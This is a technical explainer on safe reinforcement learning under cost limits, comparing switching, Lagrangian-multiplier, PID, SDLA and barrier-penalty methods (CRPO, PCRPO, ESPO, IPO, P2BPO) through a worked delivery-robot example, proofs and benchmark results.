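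However, if the two directions are exactly opposite, $\sin\varphi$ is zero and the policy stops moving, whatever its cost. This happens at any policy where every small gain in reward raises cost, and such a policy can be over the limit. Zhou and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier methods that try to improve both objectives at once: if they reach such a policy outside the limit, they can't move away from it. Their own algorithm, GCPO, caps the weight on reward when cost isn't falling fast enough, allowing reward to fall temporarily.

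### A band instead of a single switching point

PCRPO applies the joint update only in a slack band around the limit. The designer chooses an upper slack $h^+ \ge 0$ and a lower slack $h^- \le 0$, and the estimated cost determines the update:

| Estimated cost | Update |
|---|---|
| Above $d + h^+$ | Cut cost only |
| Between $d + h^-$ and $d + h^+$ | Raise reward and cut cost together |
| Below $d + h^-$ | Raise reward only |

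The weight on reward is therefore 0 above the band, one half inside it, and 1 below it. This replaces the single jump at the limit with two jumps half as large, one at each edge of the band. Noise in an estimate near 25 no longer matters much, because 24.9 and 25.1 lead to the same kind of update, but the same noise near either edge still changes the update abruptly.

In the robot example, if the band runs from 22 to 28 and each joint update within it lowers the cost by 0.5, five updates take the cost from 24 to 21.5. This is below the band, so a reward update raises the cost back to 23.5, and the cycle repeats.

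| Rule | Costs in one cycle | Average | Updates above 25 | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard switch at 25 | 26, 23, 25, 27, 24 | 25 | 2 in 5 | 4 |
| The same, with tolerance 1 | 26, 28, 25, 27, 24 | 26 | 3 in 5 | 4 |
| The same as the first, with both steps halved | 25, 26, 24.5, 25.5, 24 | 25 | 2 in 5 | 2 |
| Band from 22 to 28 | 23.5, 23, 22.5, 22, 21.5 | 22.5 | None | 2 |

The band halves the swing and removes the violations, but the policy settles 2.5 below the limit and so probably loses some reward. Under PCRPO's formulas, cost falls inside the band because both the projected and the plain average lower it, to first order, whenever PCRPO uses them, unless the directions are exactly opposite or the cost gradient is zero. A policy in the band will therefore tend to drift to the lower edge or get stuck on the way, with nothing to hold it at the limit of 25.

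An experiment by Gu and colleagues on the SafetyWalker task partly supports this. A simulated two-legged robot earns reward for forward speed, and its cost grows with the squares of its control signals, so the cost measures effort more than harm. The limit was 40, and training ignored cost for the first 640,000 steps to encourage exploration. With a fixed slack of 20 on each side of the limit, the cost converged to the boundary of the band. Judging by the formulas, this would be the lower boundary, at 20. When the slack started at 20 and shrank during training, the cost converged to the limit, and reward stayed good.

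Shrinking the band gives smooth updates early and accuracy later, but it also brings back the hard switch. Unless the steps shrink too, the band can end up much narrower than the change in cost from one update, and the method then behaves like CRPO. It is unclear how narrow the band became, because the paper describes the slack as falling gradually to zero, but its pseudocode subtracts a fraction $1/T$ of the current slack at each of $T$ updates. Taken literally, that would leave about 37% of the initial slack, or 7.4 on each side.

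Gu and colleagues tried two more settings on SafetyWalker. One had a shrinking slack above the limit and none below. The other had infinite slack above the limit, so the algorithm never optimised cost alone. They report that all four settings balanced reward and cost better than CRPO. They also tested the projection on a task where a humanoid robot stands up. A variant that projected only the cost gradient did worse on both reward and safety, which fits the formulas, because an unprojected reward gradient can still push cost up.

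PCRPO has no multiplier to tune, but it does have a band whose width needs tuning. The main SafetyWalker run used a slack of 5 on each side of the limit, while the standing task used 300 on each side of a limit of 1,200. For a one-legged hopping robot with a limit of 25, the slack was 9 below the limit and zero above it.

Its theoretical guarantee is also limited. The proof that each joint update improves performance applies to a function that is in effect reward minus cost, whose gradient is the sum of the two directions. It doesn't cover switches between kinds of update, or cases where the two directions are exactly opposite.

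### Using more samples when the gradients conflict

*Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a successor called ESPO, which keeps the band and its three kinds of update but varies the number of samples per update. Inside the band, ESPO collects more samples than the default when the gradients conflict and fewer when they agree. The reasoning is that a compromise between opposed directions needs accurate estimates of both. ESPO also collects fewer samples outside the band, where only one objective counts. This saves data but makes the cost estimate less precise just after the policy has crossed an edge, when the algorithm uses that estimate to determine whether to switch back.

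On three tasks, ESPO used between 5.1 and 6.2 million samples, compared with 8 million for both CRPO and PCRPO. On two others, it used 7.3 and 7.6 million, compared with 10 million for three multiplier-based methods. ESPO therefore saved about 22% to 36% of samples, depending on the task, although according to the paper, training time may not fall by the same proportion. On a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, both PCRPO and CRPO had difficulty staying within the cost limit during training.

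ESPO's theorem on oscillation shows that once the policy's cost is at most $d + h^+$, suitable weights at each joint update keep it there for the rest of training. The cost may still move back and forth across $d$, because the theorem only keeps it below the upper edge of the band. The theorem also lets the weights change at every step, whereas PCRPO fixes them at one half. ESPO's convergence theorem has the same rate as CRPO's and extends to PCRPO, which previously had no convergence analysis. Like CRPO's, it covers a randomly drawn policy, while the practical algorithm returns the last one.

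In one comparison, ESPO optimized reward in 99.4% of its steps and CRPO in 35.6%. ESPO's figure includes joint updates on reward and cost, so it doesn't show how much reward the agent earned. In the robot example, the hard switch optimizes reward in 60% of updates and the band does so in 100%, but the policy trained with the band settles at a lower cost and may well earn less reward.

### What later work has found

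There is less independent evidence. *CRAX* includes CRPO among seven safe reinforcement learning methods, each trained for 500 million steps with a cost limit of 25 and ten runs. None of the seven was best across all tasks. *CRAX* doesn't test PCRPO or ESPO, so the results above for those two come from the people who designed them. It also evaluates the final policy, as an engineer would, so a method whose cost cycles around 25 will pass or fail depending on where in the cycle training stops. The ESPO paper notes that several multiplier methods generally do better than CRPO on a popular set of tasks, contrary to the original CRPO experiments.

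Wagner and colleagues point out that when violations are frequent or hard to remove, CRPO and PCRPO use almost all their updates to reduce cost, so the agent hardly learns its task. Its behaviour may oscillate little in this case, because the cost estimate stays above the switching point.

Updates that only cut cost can also teach the robot to avoid a task instead of learning to do it safely. Suppose the robot can reach a customer only by crossing a busy street, and could learn to cross without any near-collisions. While it still crosses badly, the quickest way to cut cost is to stay away from the street, so it never gets the practice it needs. Wagner and colleagues construct a small such problem with a cost limit of zero, in which a policy that enters a useful state and acts safely there has zero cost and more reward. They show that CPO, which also turns to pure cost-cutting when it can't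 satisfy the limit, never raises the probability of entering that state above its starting value.

SB-TRPO does not switch between reward and cost updates. Each update must achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction possible within a permitted policy change, and it can use the rest of that change to increase reward. If the largest possible reduction is 3 and the fraction is 0.7, the update must lower cost by at least 2.1. The method aims for zero cost, so it would keep lowering a robot's cost below a limit of 25 instead of holding it there.

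Some algorithms still use hard switches. In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) limit the highest cost at any moment of a run instead of the total. They prove that the best multiplier may then fail to give the right value for the constrained problem, even in a case with two states. Their algorithm therefore compares a scaled measure of lost reward with the worst excess over the limit, and each update works only on the larger. For convex problems, *Optimization via First-Order Switching Methods* (2025) replaces the switch with a continuous weight, but its guarantee still applies to a weighted average of many iterates. Methods that use a multiplier can overshoot too, and *CSPO* (2026) aims to damp the same oscillations in one of them.

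## Why does a cost multiplier overshoot the limit, and what steadies it?

A cost multiplier overshoots because it keeps rising while the cost is above the limit. By the time the cost falls back to the limit, the multiplier is larger than it needs to be, so it pushes the cost well below the limit before shrinking again. One remedy is to make the multiplier respond to the current cost and its trend as well as to past violations. Another is to replace the gradual update with a formula that makes the multiplier a smooth function of the cost.

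### The exact best multiplier

Lagrangian methods put the reward, the cost and the limit into one expression:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Training changes the policy to raise $\mathcal{L}$ and changes the multiplier $\lambda$ to lower it. For a given $\lambda$, any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy to maximise reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.

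When the policy is held fixed at an expected cost of $c$, the only term that still depends on $\lambda$ is $\lambda(d - c)$, which is a straight line. We want the $\lambda$ between 0 and a cap $\lambda_{\max}$ that minimises it. The line slopes up if $c$ is below $d$, which puts the minimum at 0, and slopes down if $c$ is above $d$, which puts it at $\lambda_{\max}$. With a limit of 25 and a cap of 10, the best $\lambda$ is therefore 0 at a cost of 24.9 and 10 at a cost of 25.1. Yu and colleagues call this a bang-bang response and stress that it occurs even when the algorithm has the exact cost. An algorithm that used this exact minimiser would behave much like CRPO's hard switch.

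Practical algorithms therefore move $\lambda$ a little at a time:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\}.$$

This removes the jump but adds a delay. The convergence proofs generally require $\lambda$ to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that, as a result, training may produce many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

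### Why the gradual update oscillates

Suppose each policy update changes the delivery robot's cost by $4(1-\lambda)$. The cost rises by 4 with no penalty ($\lambda = 0$), stays the same at $\lambda = 1$, and falls by 4 at $\lambda = 2$. After each policy update, $\lambda$ changes by $(\text{cost} - 25)/4$, where 25 is the limit. Training starts with a cost of 21 and $\lambda = 0$. The last two columns add terms explained in the next part.

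| Update | Cost, plain rule | λ afterwards, plain rule | Cost with a proportional term | Cost with proportional and trend terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 29 | 1 | 29 | 27 |
| 3 | 29 | 2 | 27 | 27 |
| 4 | 25 | 2 | 24 | 26 |
| 5 | 21 | 1 | 23.5 | 24.5 |
| 6 | 21 | 0 | 24.8 | 24.3 |
| 7 | 25 | 0 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| 8 | 29 | 1 | 25.4 | 25 |

Under the plain rule, the cycle repeats every six updates. At update 4 the cost is back at the limit, but $\lambda$ is still 2, so the next update takes the cost down to 21.

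Control engineers would recognise the rule as integral control, because $\lambda$ is a running total of past excesses. Stooke and colleagues saw the typical sign of a badly tuned integral controller in their own runs, where the multiplier trailed the cost by a quarter of a cycle. They explain it with an analysis that Platt and Barr published in 1988. Let $x$ be the policy's parameters, $f$ the negative of the reward, $g$ the cost minus the limit, and $\alpha$ the multiplier's learning rate. In continuous time, training then follows

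$$\ddot{x} + A\dot{x} + \alpha\, g\,\nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g.$$

This equation has the same form as the one for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy back to the limit, and $A$ acts as friction. If $A$ is positive definite, the swings die out. But $A$ comes from the curvature of the reward and the cost, which the designer doesn't choose. In the robot example both are straight lines, so $A$ is zero and the swings never die out.

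The plain rule does control the average cost. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) uses a version that divides the excess, $c-d$, by $d$ and caps $\lambda$. As long as $\lambda$ stays below its cap, each update adds at least $\eta(c-d)/d$ to it, so if $\lambda$ starts at zero, the total excess can't be more than $d\lambda_{\max}/\eta$. With $d = 25$, $\eta = 0.01$ and a cap of 10, that is 25,000, or an average of at most 2.5 per update over 10,000 updates. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz note that this doesn't make any single policy or episode safe. In the robot's cycle, for example, the costs average exactly 25, but a third of the policies are over the limit.

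On a Safety Gym task with the four-legged robot, Stooke and colleagues found that raising the multiplier's learning rate made the swings in cost smaller and shorter until they disappeared, but reward fell. At a high rate, the weight on cost, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, jumped between its extremes, so the gradual update behaved almost like the bang-bang response. Ji and colleagues warn that a high learning rate causes excessive oscillation, which is consistent with this result if they mean swings in the multiplier rather than in cost.

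### Proportional and trend terms

The remedy that Stooke and colleagues proposed is PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative:

$$\lambda = \max\{0,\ K_P\,(J_c - d) + K_I\, I + K_D\,(J_c - J_c^{\text{prev}})_+\}.$$

$I$ is the running total of past excesses, kept at or above zero. The first term responds to the current excess, so the penalty drops as soon as the cost does. In the spring equation it adds $K_P\nabla g\nabla g^\top$ to $A$, which is friction only in the direction that changes cost. The last term responds to a rising cost and ignores a falling one, so it can act before the policy breaks the limit. In the table, with $K_P = K_D = 1/8$, it already sets $\lambda$ to 0.5 at update 1, and the cost peaks at 27 instead of 29.

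An older technique, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a penalty proportional to $g^2$. This has a similar damping effect, but it also adds a curvature term that may work against the damping. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) tests the technique on policies that generate actions by removing noise step by step, and reports a steadier multiplier and a faster approach to the safety threshold than with the standard Lagrangian.

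In the Safety Gym experiments, the proportional term damped most oscillations and kept reward high over a wide range of integral gains. The trend term removed the remaining overshoot in the example Stooke and colleagues show. They tuned the gains by hand, and many of their comparisons average only four runs. Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies the required $\lambda$ by 10, so gains that suit one task may fail on another. To correct for this, they scaled the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, which made the learning curves nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

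Later tests of PID control are less favourable. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared fixed, gradually updated and PID-controlled multipliers on Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, averaging results over ten seeds. PID control could reduce the oscillations, but it was highly sensitive to its gains and did not consistently beat the plain gradual update. They conclude that it shifts the stability problem instead of solving it. With a limit of 25, the gradual update matched the best fixed multiplier on two tasks and beat it on the other two, which they attribute to the very different path that learning takes when $\lambda$ changes.

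*Saute RL* (2022) likewise reports no significant difference between PID control and a plain multiplier method, even after a lot of tuning. On a car navigation task, PID control had a lower average cost during training, 13.7 against 16.7, but a higher 99th percentile, 83 against 64.

When the limit is tight and the first policies are unsafe, the integral term's running total grows quickly and can take a long time to shrink. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the total with a weighted average of recent excesses. This stops the build-up, but once training settles, the average equals the current excess, so $\lambda$ can stay positive only if the cost stays above the limit. Stooke and colleagues keep the full integral because it removes lasting violations.

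### Regularising the multiplier

Instead of tuning a controller, a designer can bend the straight line that causes the bang-bang response. Adding $\lambda^2/(2\beta)$ to $\lambda(d-c)$ turns it into a parabola with its minimum at

$$\lambda = \beta\,(c-d)_+ ,$$

up to the cap. The multiplier is now zero below the limit and rises in proportion to the excess above it. With $\beta = 0.1$, a cost of 25.1 gives $\lambda = 0.01$ instead of 10.

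However, some violation has to remain, because the robot's cost holds steady only when $\lambda = 1$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ that requires a cost of 35. A larger $\beta$ reduces the violation but makes the response steeper. At $\beta = 0.5$ the steady cost would be 27, but a robot that starts at the limit never reaches it. Its cost alternates between 25 and 29 because each correction is twice as large as the error. A continuous response can therefore still oscillate if it is too steep.

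Quadratic regularisation does help with proofs. Montenegro and colleagues use it in C-PG, the algorithm behind their deterministic policies, which alternates between updating the policy and a regularised multiplier. They prove a last-iterate guarantee, which covers the policy at the end of training, whereas CRPO's guarantee covers a policy drawn at random from the training run. Earlier last-iterate results applied only to softmax policies, which choose among a finite list of actions, and their convergence rates depended on the number of states and actions. C-PG allows continuous states and actions and several limits at once.

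Its proof makes two main assumptions. First, the Lagrangian must have a saddle point, a policy and multiplier that are each best against the other. Second, for every $\lambda$, the gradient must be sizeable whenever the policy is far from the best, up to a fixed error, so training can't get stuck at a very poor policy. The regularisation also biases the answer, as in the robot example, and reducing the bias requires a steeper response.

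The entropy bonus from the three-route example cannot replace the quadratic term. When the policy is held fixed, the entropy is a constant in $\mathcal{L}$, so it does not affect which $\lambda$ is best, and the bang-bang response remains.

### Structural Dual Adaptation

Yu and colleagues wanted a smooth response that can begin before the policy breaks the limit. Their method, Structural Dual Adaptation (SDLA), collects a batch of runs and chooses the $\lambda$ between 0 and $\lambda_{\max}$ that minimises

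$$g(\lambda) = \tau \log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{(R-\lambda C)/\tau}\right] + \lambda\,(d - c) + \frac{\lambda^2}{2\beta}.$$

$R$ and $C$ are the total discounted reward and cost of a single run, $c$ is the average of $C$, and $\tau$ is a temperature. The last two terms are the parabola from before. The first adds information about which runs are doing well. Its slope is $-m(\lambda)$, where $m(\lambda)$ is a weighted average of the runs' costs, with more weight on runs where $R - \lambda C$ is high. Setting the slope of $g$ to zero gives

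$$\lambda = \beta\,\bigl(c + m(\lambda) - d\bigr),$$

as long as the answer lies between 0 and the cap. The multiplier is positive exactly when $c + m(0) > d$. If all runs cost the same, then $m = c$, and the penalty begins at half the limit. For the robot it starts at 12.5 and, with $\beta = 0.1$, is 1.5 at a cost of 20 and 2.5 at 25.

When runs differ, the starting point $m(0)$ depends on whether the runs with higher rewards also have higher costs. Suppose half of the robot's runs earn a reward of 10 at a cost of 6, and the other half earn 12 at a cost of 18. The average cost is 12, but with $\tau = 1$ the higher-reward runs get about seven times the weight, so $m(0)$ is 16.6 and the penalty is already active. If every run cost 12, the penalty would be zero. As $\lambda$ rises, costly runs lose weight and $m(\lambda)$ falls, so here $\lambda$ settles at about 0.11 rather than the 0.36 we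 would expect from $m(0)$ alone.

From one policy to the next, the exact response changes by at most $\beta$ times the sum of the changes in $c$ and $m$, with both values of $m$ taken at the old multiplier. If $c$ and $m$ both rise by 2 and $\beta = 0.1$, then $\lambda$ moves by at most 0.4. The move is smaller when the weighted costs vary more between runs.

The algorithm finds $\lambda$ by ternary search, which discards a third of the interval each round, so fifteen rounds narrow a range of 10 to about 0.02. The search has no learning rate to tune, but $\beta$, $\tau$ and the cap must still be set. Some delay remains because the policy update uses the multiplier from the previous batch.

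### What the guarantees assume

SDLA's convergence theorem concerns a feedback loop in which a change in $\lambda$ changes the best policy, and the new policy in turn changes $\lambda$. Yu and colleagues bound the strength of each response and call the product of the two bounds $q$. If $q < 1$, a disturbance shrinks as it goes round the loop, and the policy and multiplier converge to a single resting point. This is again a last-iterate result. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a policy that stores a separate probability for each action in each state, an entropy bonus, and a positive chance of starting in every state. Exact convergence also requires that the policy be optimised more and more thoroughly between multiplier updates and that the errors in the critics and in $\lambda$ vanish. If the errors only stay bounded, the policy ends up within a bounded distance of the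 resting point.

A small enough $\beta$ always gives $q < 1$, but the constants in the formula are too large to be useful at practical settings. One of them contains $e^{(\bar R + \lambda_{\max}\bar C)/\tau}$, where $\bar R$ and $\bar C$ are the largest possible discounted reward and cost. If reward and cost are each at most 1 per step, with $\gamma = 0.99$, $\tau = 1$ and $\lambda_{\max} = 10$, the exponent is 1,100 and the constant exceeds $10^{477}$. The formula would then require a $\beta$ far smaller than a computer's rounding error, whereas the experiments use 0.1. The real loop may be much less sensitive than these worst-case constants imply, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

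The policy at the resting point may not be the best permitted one either. It is the best for the problem with the entropy bonus only if $\beta$ equals the optimal multiplier divided by the weighted cost at the optimum, and nobody knows either number before training. If all of the robot's runs cost the same, the required $\beta$ is $1/25 = 0.04$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the cost would settle at 17.5, which is safe but gives up some reward.

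Without this matching, Yu and colleagues bound both the violation and the lost reward. A larger $\beta$ tightens the bound on the violation but loosens the bound on the lost reward, which is $\beta \bar C^2/4$. With the numbers above, the bound on the lost reward is 250, which is too loose to be useful because the largest possible discounted reward is 100.

One of their results is local and doesn't need a table of probabilities. It depends on how $\lambda$ compares with $\langle g_r, g_c\rangle/\|g_c\|^2$, the reward gained per unit of margin used. If $\lambda$ is lower than this rate and the policy is within the limit, a small enough step raises both reward and cost without crossing the limit. If $\lambda$ is higher, a small enough step lowers cost. The result assumes exact gradients and smooth functions, and it gives no fixed size for the step. Convergence, final cost and final reward therefore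 remain unproved for the neural networks in the experiments.

### How well it works in experiments

Yu and colleagues tested SDLA on five simulated robots with speed limits, using OmniSafe's versions of the tasks, a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. Among the PPO-based methods that met the limit, SDLA with PPO earned the highest average reward on four robots. On the fifth, a four-legged Ant, it earned 3,200 and the plain multiplier earned 3,206, a tie given the spread between seeds. Combined with SAC, which also learns from stored past experience, SDLA beat the plain multiplier with SAC on all five robots.

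For two robots they reran the plain method and logged every update, which gives the cleanest evidence about behaviour near the limit:

| | Ant, plain | Ant, SDLA | Walker2d, plain | Walker2d, SDLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates above the limit | 38.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 13.0% |
| Average overshoot | 3.25 | 0.18 | 4.90 | 1.41 |
| Updates that cross the limit | 5.2% | 3.4% | 9.0% | 4.0% |
| Average change in λ | 0.0075 | 0.0865 | 0.0115 | 0.1154 |

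In the last row, SDLA moves the multiplier ten times as much as the plain rule, although its purpose is to make the response smooth. A smooth response is one in which a small change in cost produces a small change in $\lambda$, and it can still be quick. Part of the improvement probably also comes from aiming below the limit, since the penalty starts well inside it.

The ablations on Ant help separate these effects. Each variant keeps the run weighting but either changes the number that multiplies $\lambda$ in the middle term or drops the quadratic term.

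| Middle term | Quadratic term | Reward | Final cost | Updates above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda(d-c)$, as in SDLA | Yes | 3,200 | 19.7 | 6.7% |
| $\lambda(d-c)$ | No | 3,086 | 12.3 | Not reported |
| $\lambda d$ | Yes | 3,227 | 51.4 | 52.9% |
| $\lambda d$ | No | 3,136 | 40.9 | 27.8% |
| $\lambda d/2$ | Yes | 3,169 | 25.5 | 24.8% |

Including the current average cost matters most, because it keeps the final cost below 25 with or without the quadratic term, and no variant without it does so. The quadratic term mainly steadies the multiplier, whose average change grows from 0.09 to 0.80 without it. The last variant is the fairest comparison, because Yu and colleagues chose its $\beta$ so that it starts at the same cost and rises at the same rate as SDLA when all runs have the same cost. It still broke the limit almost four times as often as SDLA, probably because it relies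 entirely on the weighted average, which can rest on very few runs. With $\tau = 1$, a value of $R - \lambda C$ that is 5 higher multiplies a run's weight by about 150. Yu and colleagues tried only temperatures from 1 to 2, so their tests neither confirm nor rule out this explanation.

The other benchmark, HASARD, has six tasks at three levels of difficulty, and the agent sees them through a first-person camera. SDLA was the only one of seven methods to meet the cost limit in all 18 settings, and in each it earned the most reward among the methods that met the limit. PID control met the limit in nine settings and exceeded it by no more than 5% in the other nine, which this scoring counts as failures. It also earned more reward than the plain multiplier in all 18, which is better support for PID than the navigation tests gave. But SDLA earned more than PID control in 17 settings while incurring,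 on average, about two thirds of the permitted cost.

These comparisons are less controlled than the ones on Ant. The SDLA figures come from five new runs per setting, while the baseline figures come from archived runs, usually three per setting. On the easiest level of a task called Armament Burden, SDLA earned a reward of 19.5 and PPO without any limit earned 9.7. A limit can't raise the best attainable reward, so the PPO runs must have missed much better policies. Perhaps the penalty helped the agent explore, or perhaps the new runs differed from the old ones in some other way.

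Yu and colleagues also report that SDLA earned more reward than human players in six settings, and at a lower cost in four of those. Each human figure is an average over ten episodes, and one of the six leads is only 0.2 (243.3 to 243.1).

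## How do penalties that start before the limit work?

A penalty that starts before the limit puts some weight on reducing cost while the policy is still within the limit, and the weight grows as the margin shrinks. The policy is therefore corrected gradually as it approaches the limit, rather than only after exceeding it. However, it may settle below the limit and earn less reward than the limit allows.

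### Four penalty shapes

Let $x = J_c - d$, so $x$ is negative within the limit, and suppose training maximises $J_r - p(x)$ for some penalty $p$. The direction of fastest improvement is then $g_r - p'(x)\,g_c$. The slope $p'(x)$ weights the cost gradient, as $\lambda$ did in the last section, so behaviour near the limit depends on the penalty's slope, not its height.

| Penalty | Formula | Slope just inside | Slope just outside |
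|---|---|---|---|
| Step | $0$ if $x \le 0$, otherwise $M$ | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp | $k\max(0, x)$ | 0 | $k$ |
| Softplus | $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1+e^{\beta x})$ | Slightly below ½ | Slightly above ½ |
| Logarithmic barrier | $-\frac{1}{t}\ln(-x)$ | $1/(t \times \text{margin})$, which grows without bound | Undefined |

The step has the right optimum, but it provides no signal for gradient training. In the three-route case with $d = 1$, a step of height 10 reduces route C's score from 20 to 10, so the best policy is the half-and-half mixture of A and B, which scores 13. But the slope of the step is zero on both sides of the limit, so gradient training would push the robot's cost up through the limit and beyond it. The ramp has a slope above the limit, but its weight on cost jumps from 0 to $k$ at the limit.

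The softplus rounds off the corner of the ramp. Its slope is $1/(1+e^{-\beta x})$, which is continuous, and $\beta$ determines how quickly it rises. With a limit of 25, the delivery robot's weights would be:

| | Cost 23 ($x=-2$) | Cost 25 ($x=0$) | Cost 27 ($x=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| $\beta = 10$ | 0.000000002 | 0.50 | 0.999999998 |

With $\beta = 10$, the weight again changes almost in a single step, with nearly all of the change between costs of 24.5 and 25.5. That range is much narrower than the standard error of 4 in the earlier 25-run example, so the smoothing would have little effect on training even though the formula is still smooth.

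### Logarithmic barriers and IPO

The logarithmic barrier comes from interior-point methods, which approach the best solution from inside the permitted set. *IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2020) brought the idea to safe reinforcement learning. Its algorithm, interior-point policy optimisation, adds a logarithmic term to the objective for each limit and trains the policy with ordinary gradients.

With $t = 20$, the robot's weight on cost is 0.01 at a cost of 20, 0.05 at 24, 0.5 at 24.9 and 5 at 24.99. However much reward the robot gains per unit of cost, the weight exceeds that rate before the cost reaches the limit, so a policy that follows the exact gradient in small enough steps will stop below the limit. In the three-route case with $d = 1$, where the rate is 3, the weight reaches 3 when the average cost is 1/60 below the limit. The robot settles at an average cost of 0.983 and a reward of 12.95,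 which is 0.05 below the best.

That loss is exactly $1/t$. The weight times the margin is always $1/t$, and because the problem is linear in the occupancy measure, it follows by duality that the lost reward with $m$ limits is at most $m/t$. Raising $t$ reduces the loss but makes the weight rise later and more sharply.

The barrier keeps the cost below the limit only if the steps are small. According to *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the repulsion from the limit suits safe exploration as long as no step is large enough to cross the limit. Suppose each update changes the robot's cost by $4(1-\lambda)$, as in the last section, where $\lambda$ is now the barrier's slope. From a cost of 24.9, the next update adds 2 and takes the cost to 26.9, where the penalty is the logarithm of a negative number and so is undefined.

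The method must start from a policy within the limit for the same reason. If the first policy averages 60 near-collisions, there is no objective to improve. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025), which uses logarithmic barriers for games whose players share constraints, assumes a starting point strictly inside the limits. Without one, even a two-player game with fairly simple constraints can require solving an NP-hard problem. A delivery robot could perhaps start by standing still, but a robot that has to balance has no equally easy starting policy.

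### P2BPO: a barrier that lets some penalty through

Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, in *P2BPO* (2024), wanted a penalty that exists on both sides of the limit. They begin with a ramp whose slope $\chi$ adapts to the violations:

$$\chi \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \chi + \eta\,(J_c - d)\}.$$

The method uses the same plain multiplier update but replaces the ramp with a softplus, so a small penalty applies even when the cost is below the limit. The parameter $\beta$ is called the permeability parameter, although a higher $\beta$ makes the penalty below the limit smaller.

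The adaptive factor $\chi$ is essential because the slope of a plain softplus never exceeds 1. In the three-route case, every extra unit of cost brings at least 4/3 units of reward. With a plain softplus and a limit of 1, the robot would therefore go all the way to C, at a cost of 5. The printed objective omits $\chi$, but the training loop updates it, so presumably $\chi$ multiplies the softplus as it did the ramp. The weight at the limit is then $\chi/2$, and $\chi$ settles at 6, where the robot's cost equals the limit.

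On this reading, P2BPO is a multiplier method that responds immediately to the current cost, much like the proportional term in PID control. Its running total can still lag.

Its main theorem concerns the optimal value of the plain softplus problem, written as a minimisation of penalty minus reward. This value exceeds that of the constrained problem by at most $m\ln 2/\beta$. The proof goes as follows:

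1. At the optimum, the reward gradient balances the cost gradients, each weighted by its softplus slope $\sigma(\beta x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$.
2. The same policy therefore balances the Lagrangian when the multipliers equal those slopes.
3. The Lagrangian contains $x\,\sigma(\beta x)$ where the penalised objective contains the softplus. The proof replaces one with the other, at an error of at most $\ln 2/\beta$ per limit.
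4. The Lagrangian's minimum can't exceed the constrained optimum, which gives the bound.

The approximation in the third step is sound because its error is largest at $x = 0$, where it is exactly $\ln 2/\beta$. The second step is weaker, since a zero gradient guarantees a minimum only in convex problems. But the bound holds without that step, because the best permitted policy is a candidate for the penalised problem and its softplus penalty is at most $\ln 2/\beta$ per limit.

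The bound limits how much reward the policy can lose, but not how far its cost can exceed the limit. With $\beta = 10$, the robot on route C scores about $20 - 4 = 16$, which is above the required $13 - 0.07$, even though its cost is five times the limit. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the policy is safe with high probability, although Dey and colleagues write that their proof ensures this.

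The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the units of $x$, because the paper's formulas multiply $x$ by $1-\gamma$ before applying the softplus. If $\gamma = 0.99$, then $\beta = 10$ acts on actual costs like $\beta = 0.1$, and the weights at 23, 25 and 27 are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 instead of jumping almost straight from 0 to 1. The bound, measured in total discounted reward, grows from 0.07 to 6.9.

This helps to explain what happened when Dey and colleagues tried $\beta$ at 1, 10, 15 and 100 on a task where a humanoid robot runs. The gentlest setting, $\beta = 1$, surprisingly produced a wave-like cost and a poor reward. After the rescaling, its softplus slope stays between 0.44 and 0.50 everywhere inside the limit, so the penalty acts almost like a plain multiplier and the cost oscillates as it would with one. At $\beta = 100$ the cost fluctuated close to the limit, and $\beta = 10$ gave the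 steadiest cost and the best reward.

### The eight-environment comparison

Dey and colleagues compared P2BPO with eight other methods on eight tasks, using a cost limit of 25 and three seeds. Each run lasted 15 million steps, and the figures are averages over 128 test episodes. The other methods below include PPO with a plain or PID-controlled multiplier, APPO, which uses an augmented Lagrangian, and P3O, which uses a ramp.

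| Task | P2BPO reward (cost) | Best rival within the limit | IPO reward (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Run | 992 (4.4) | Plain multiplier, 983 (2.4) | 1,175 (54) |
| Humanoid Run | 4,632 (0) | PID, 4,412 (0) | 4,210 (0) |
| Ball Circle | 728 (25) | PID, 706 (25) | 734 (32) |
| Car Circle | 1,275 (25) | Plain multiplier, 1,223 (22) | 1,276 (41) |
| PointGoal1 | 12 (27) | Plain multiplier, 15 (20) | 22 (37) |
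| CarGoal1 | 15 (22) | Plain multiplier, 14 (21) | 24 (42) |
| PointButton1 | 3.8 (24) | APPO, 1.2 (23) | 12 (77) |
| CarButton1 | −0.2 (24) | P3O, −1.9 (23) | 6.6 (143) |

The paper claims that P2BPO earns the highest reward within the limit on seven of the eight tasks, and the averages support this. It describes P2BPO as marginally over the limit on the eighth, PointGoal1, but the plain multiplier had both higher reward and lower cost there.

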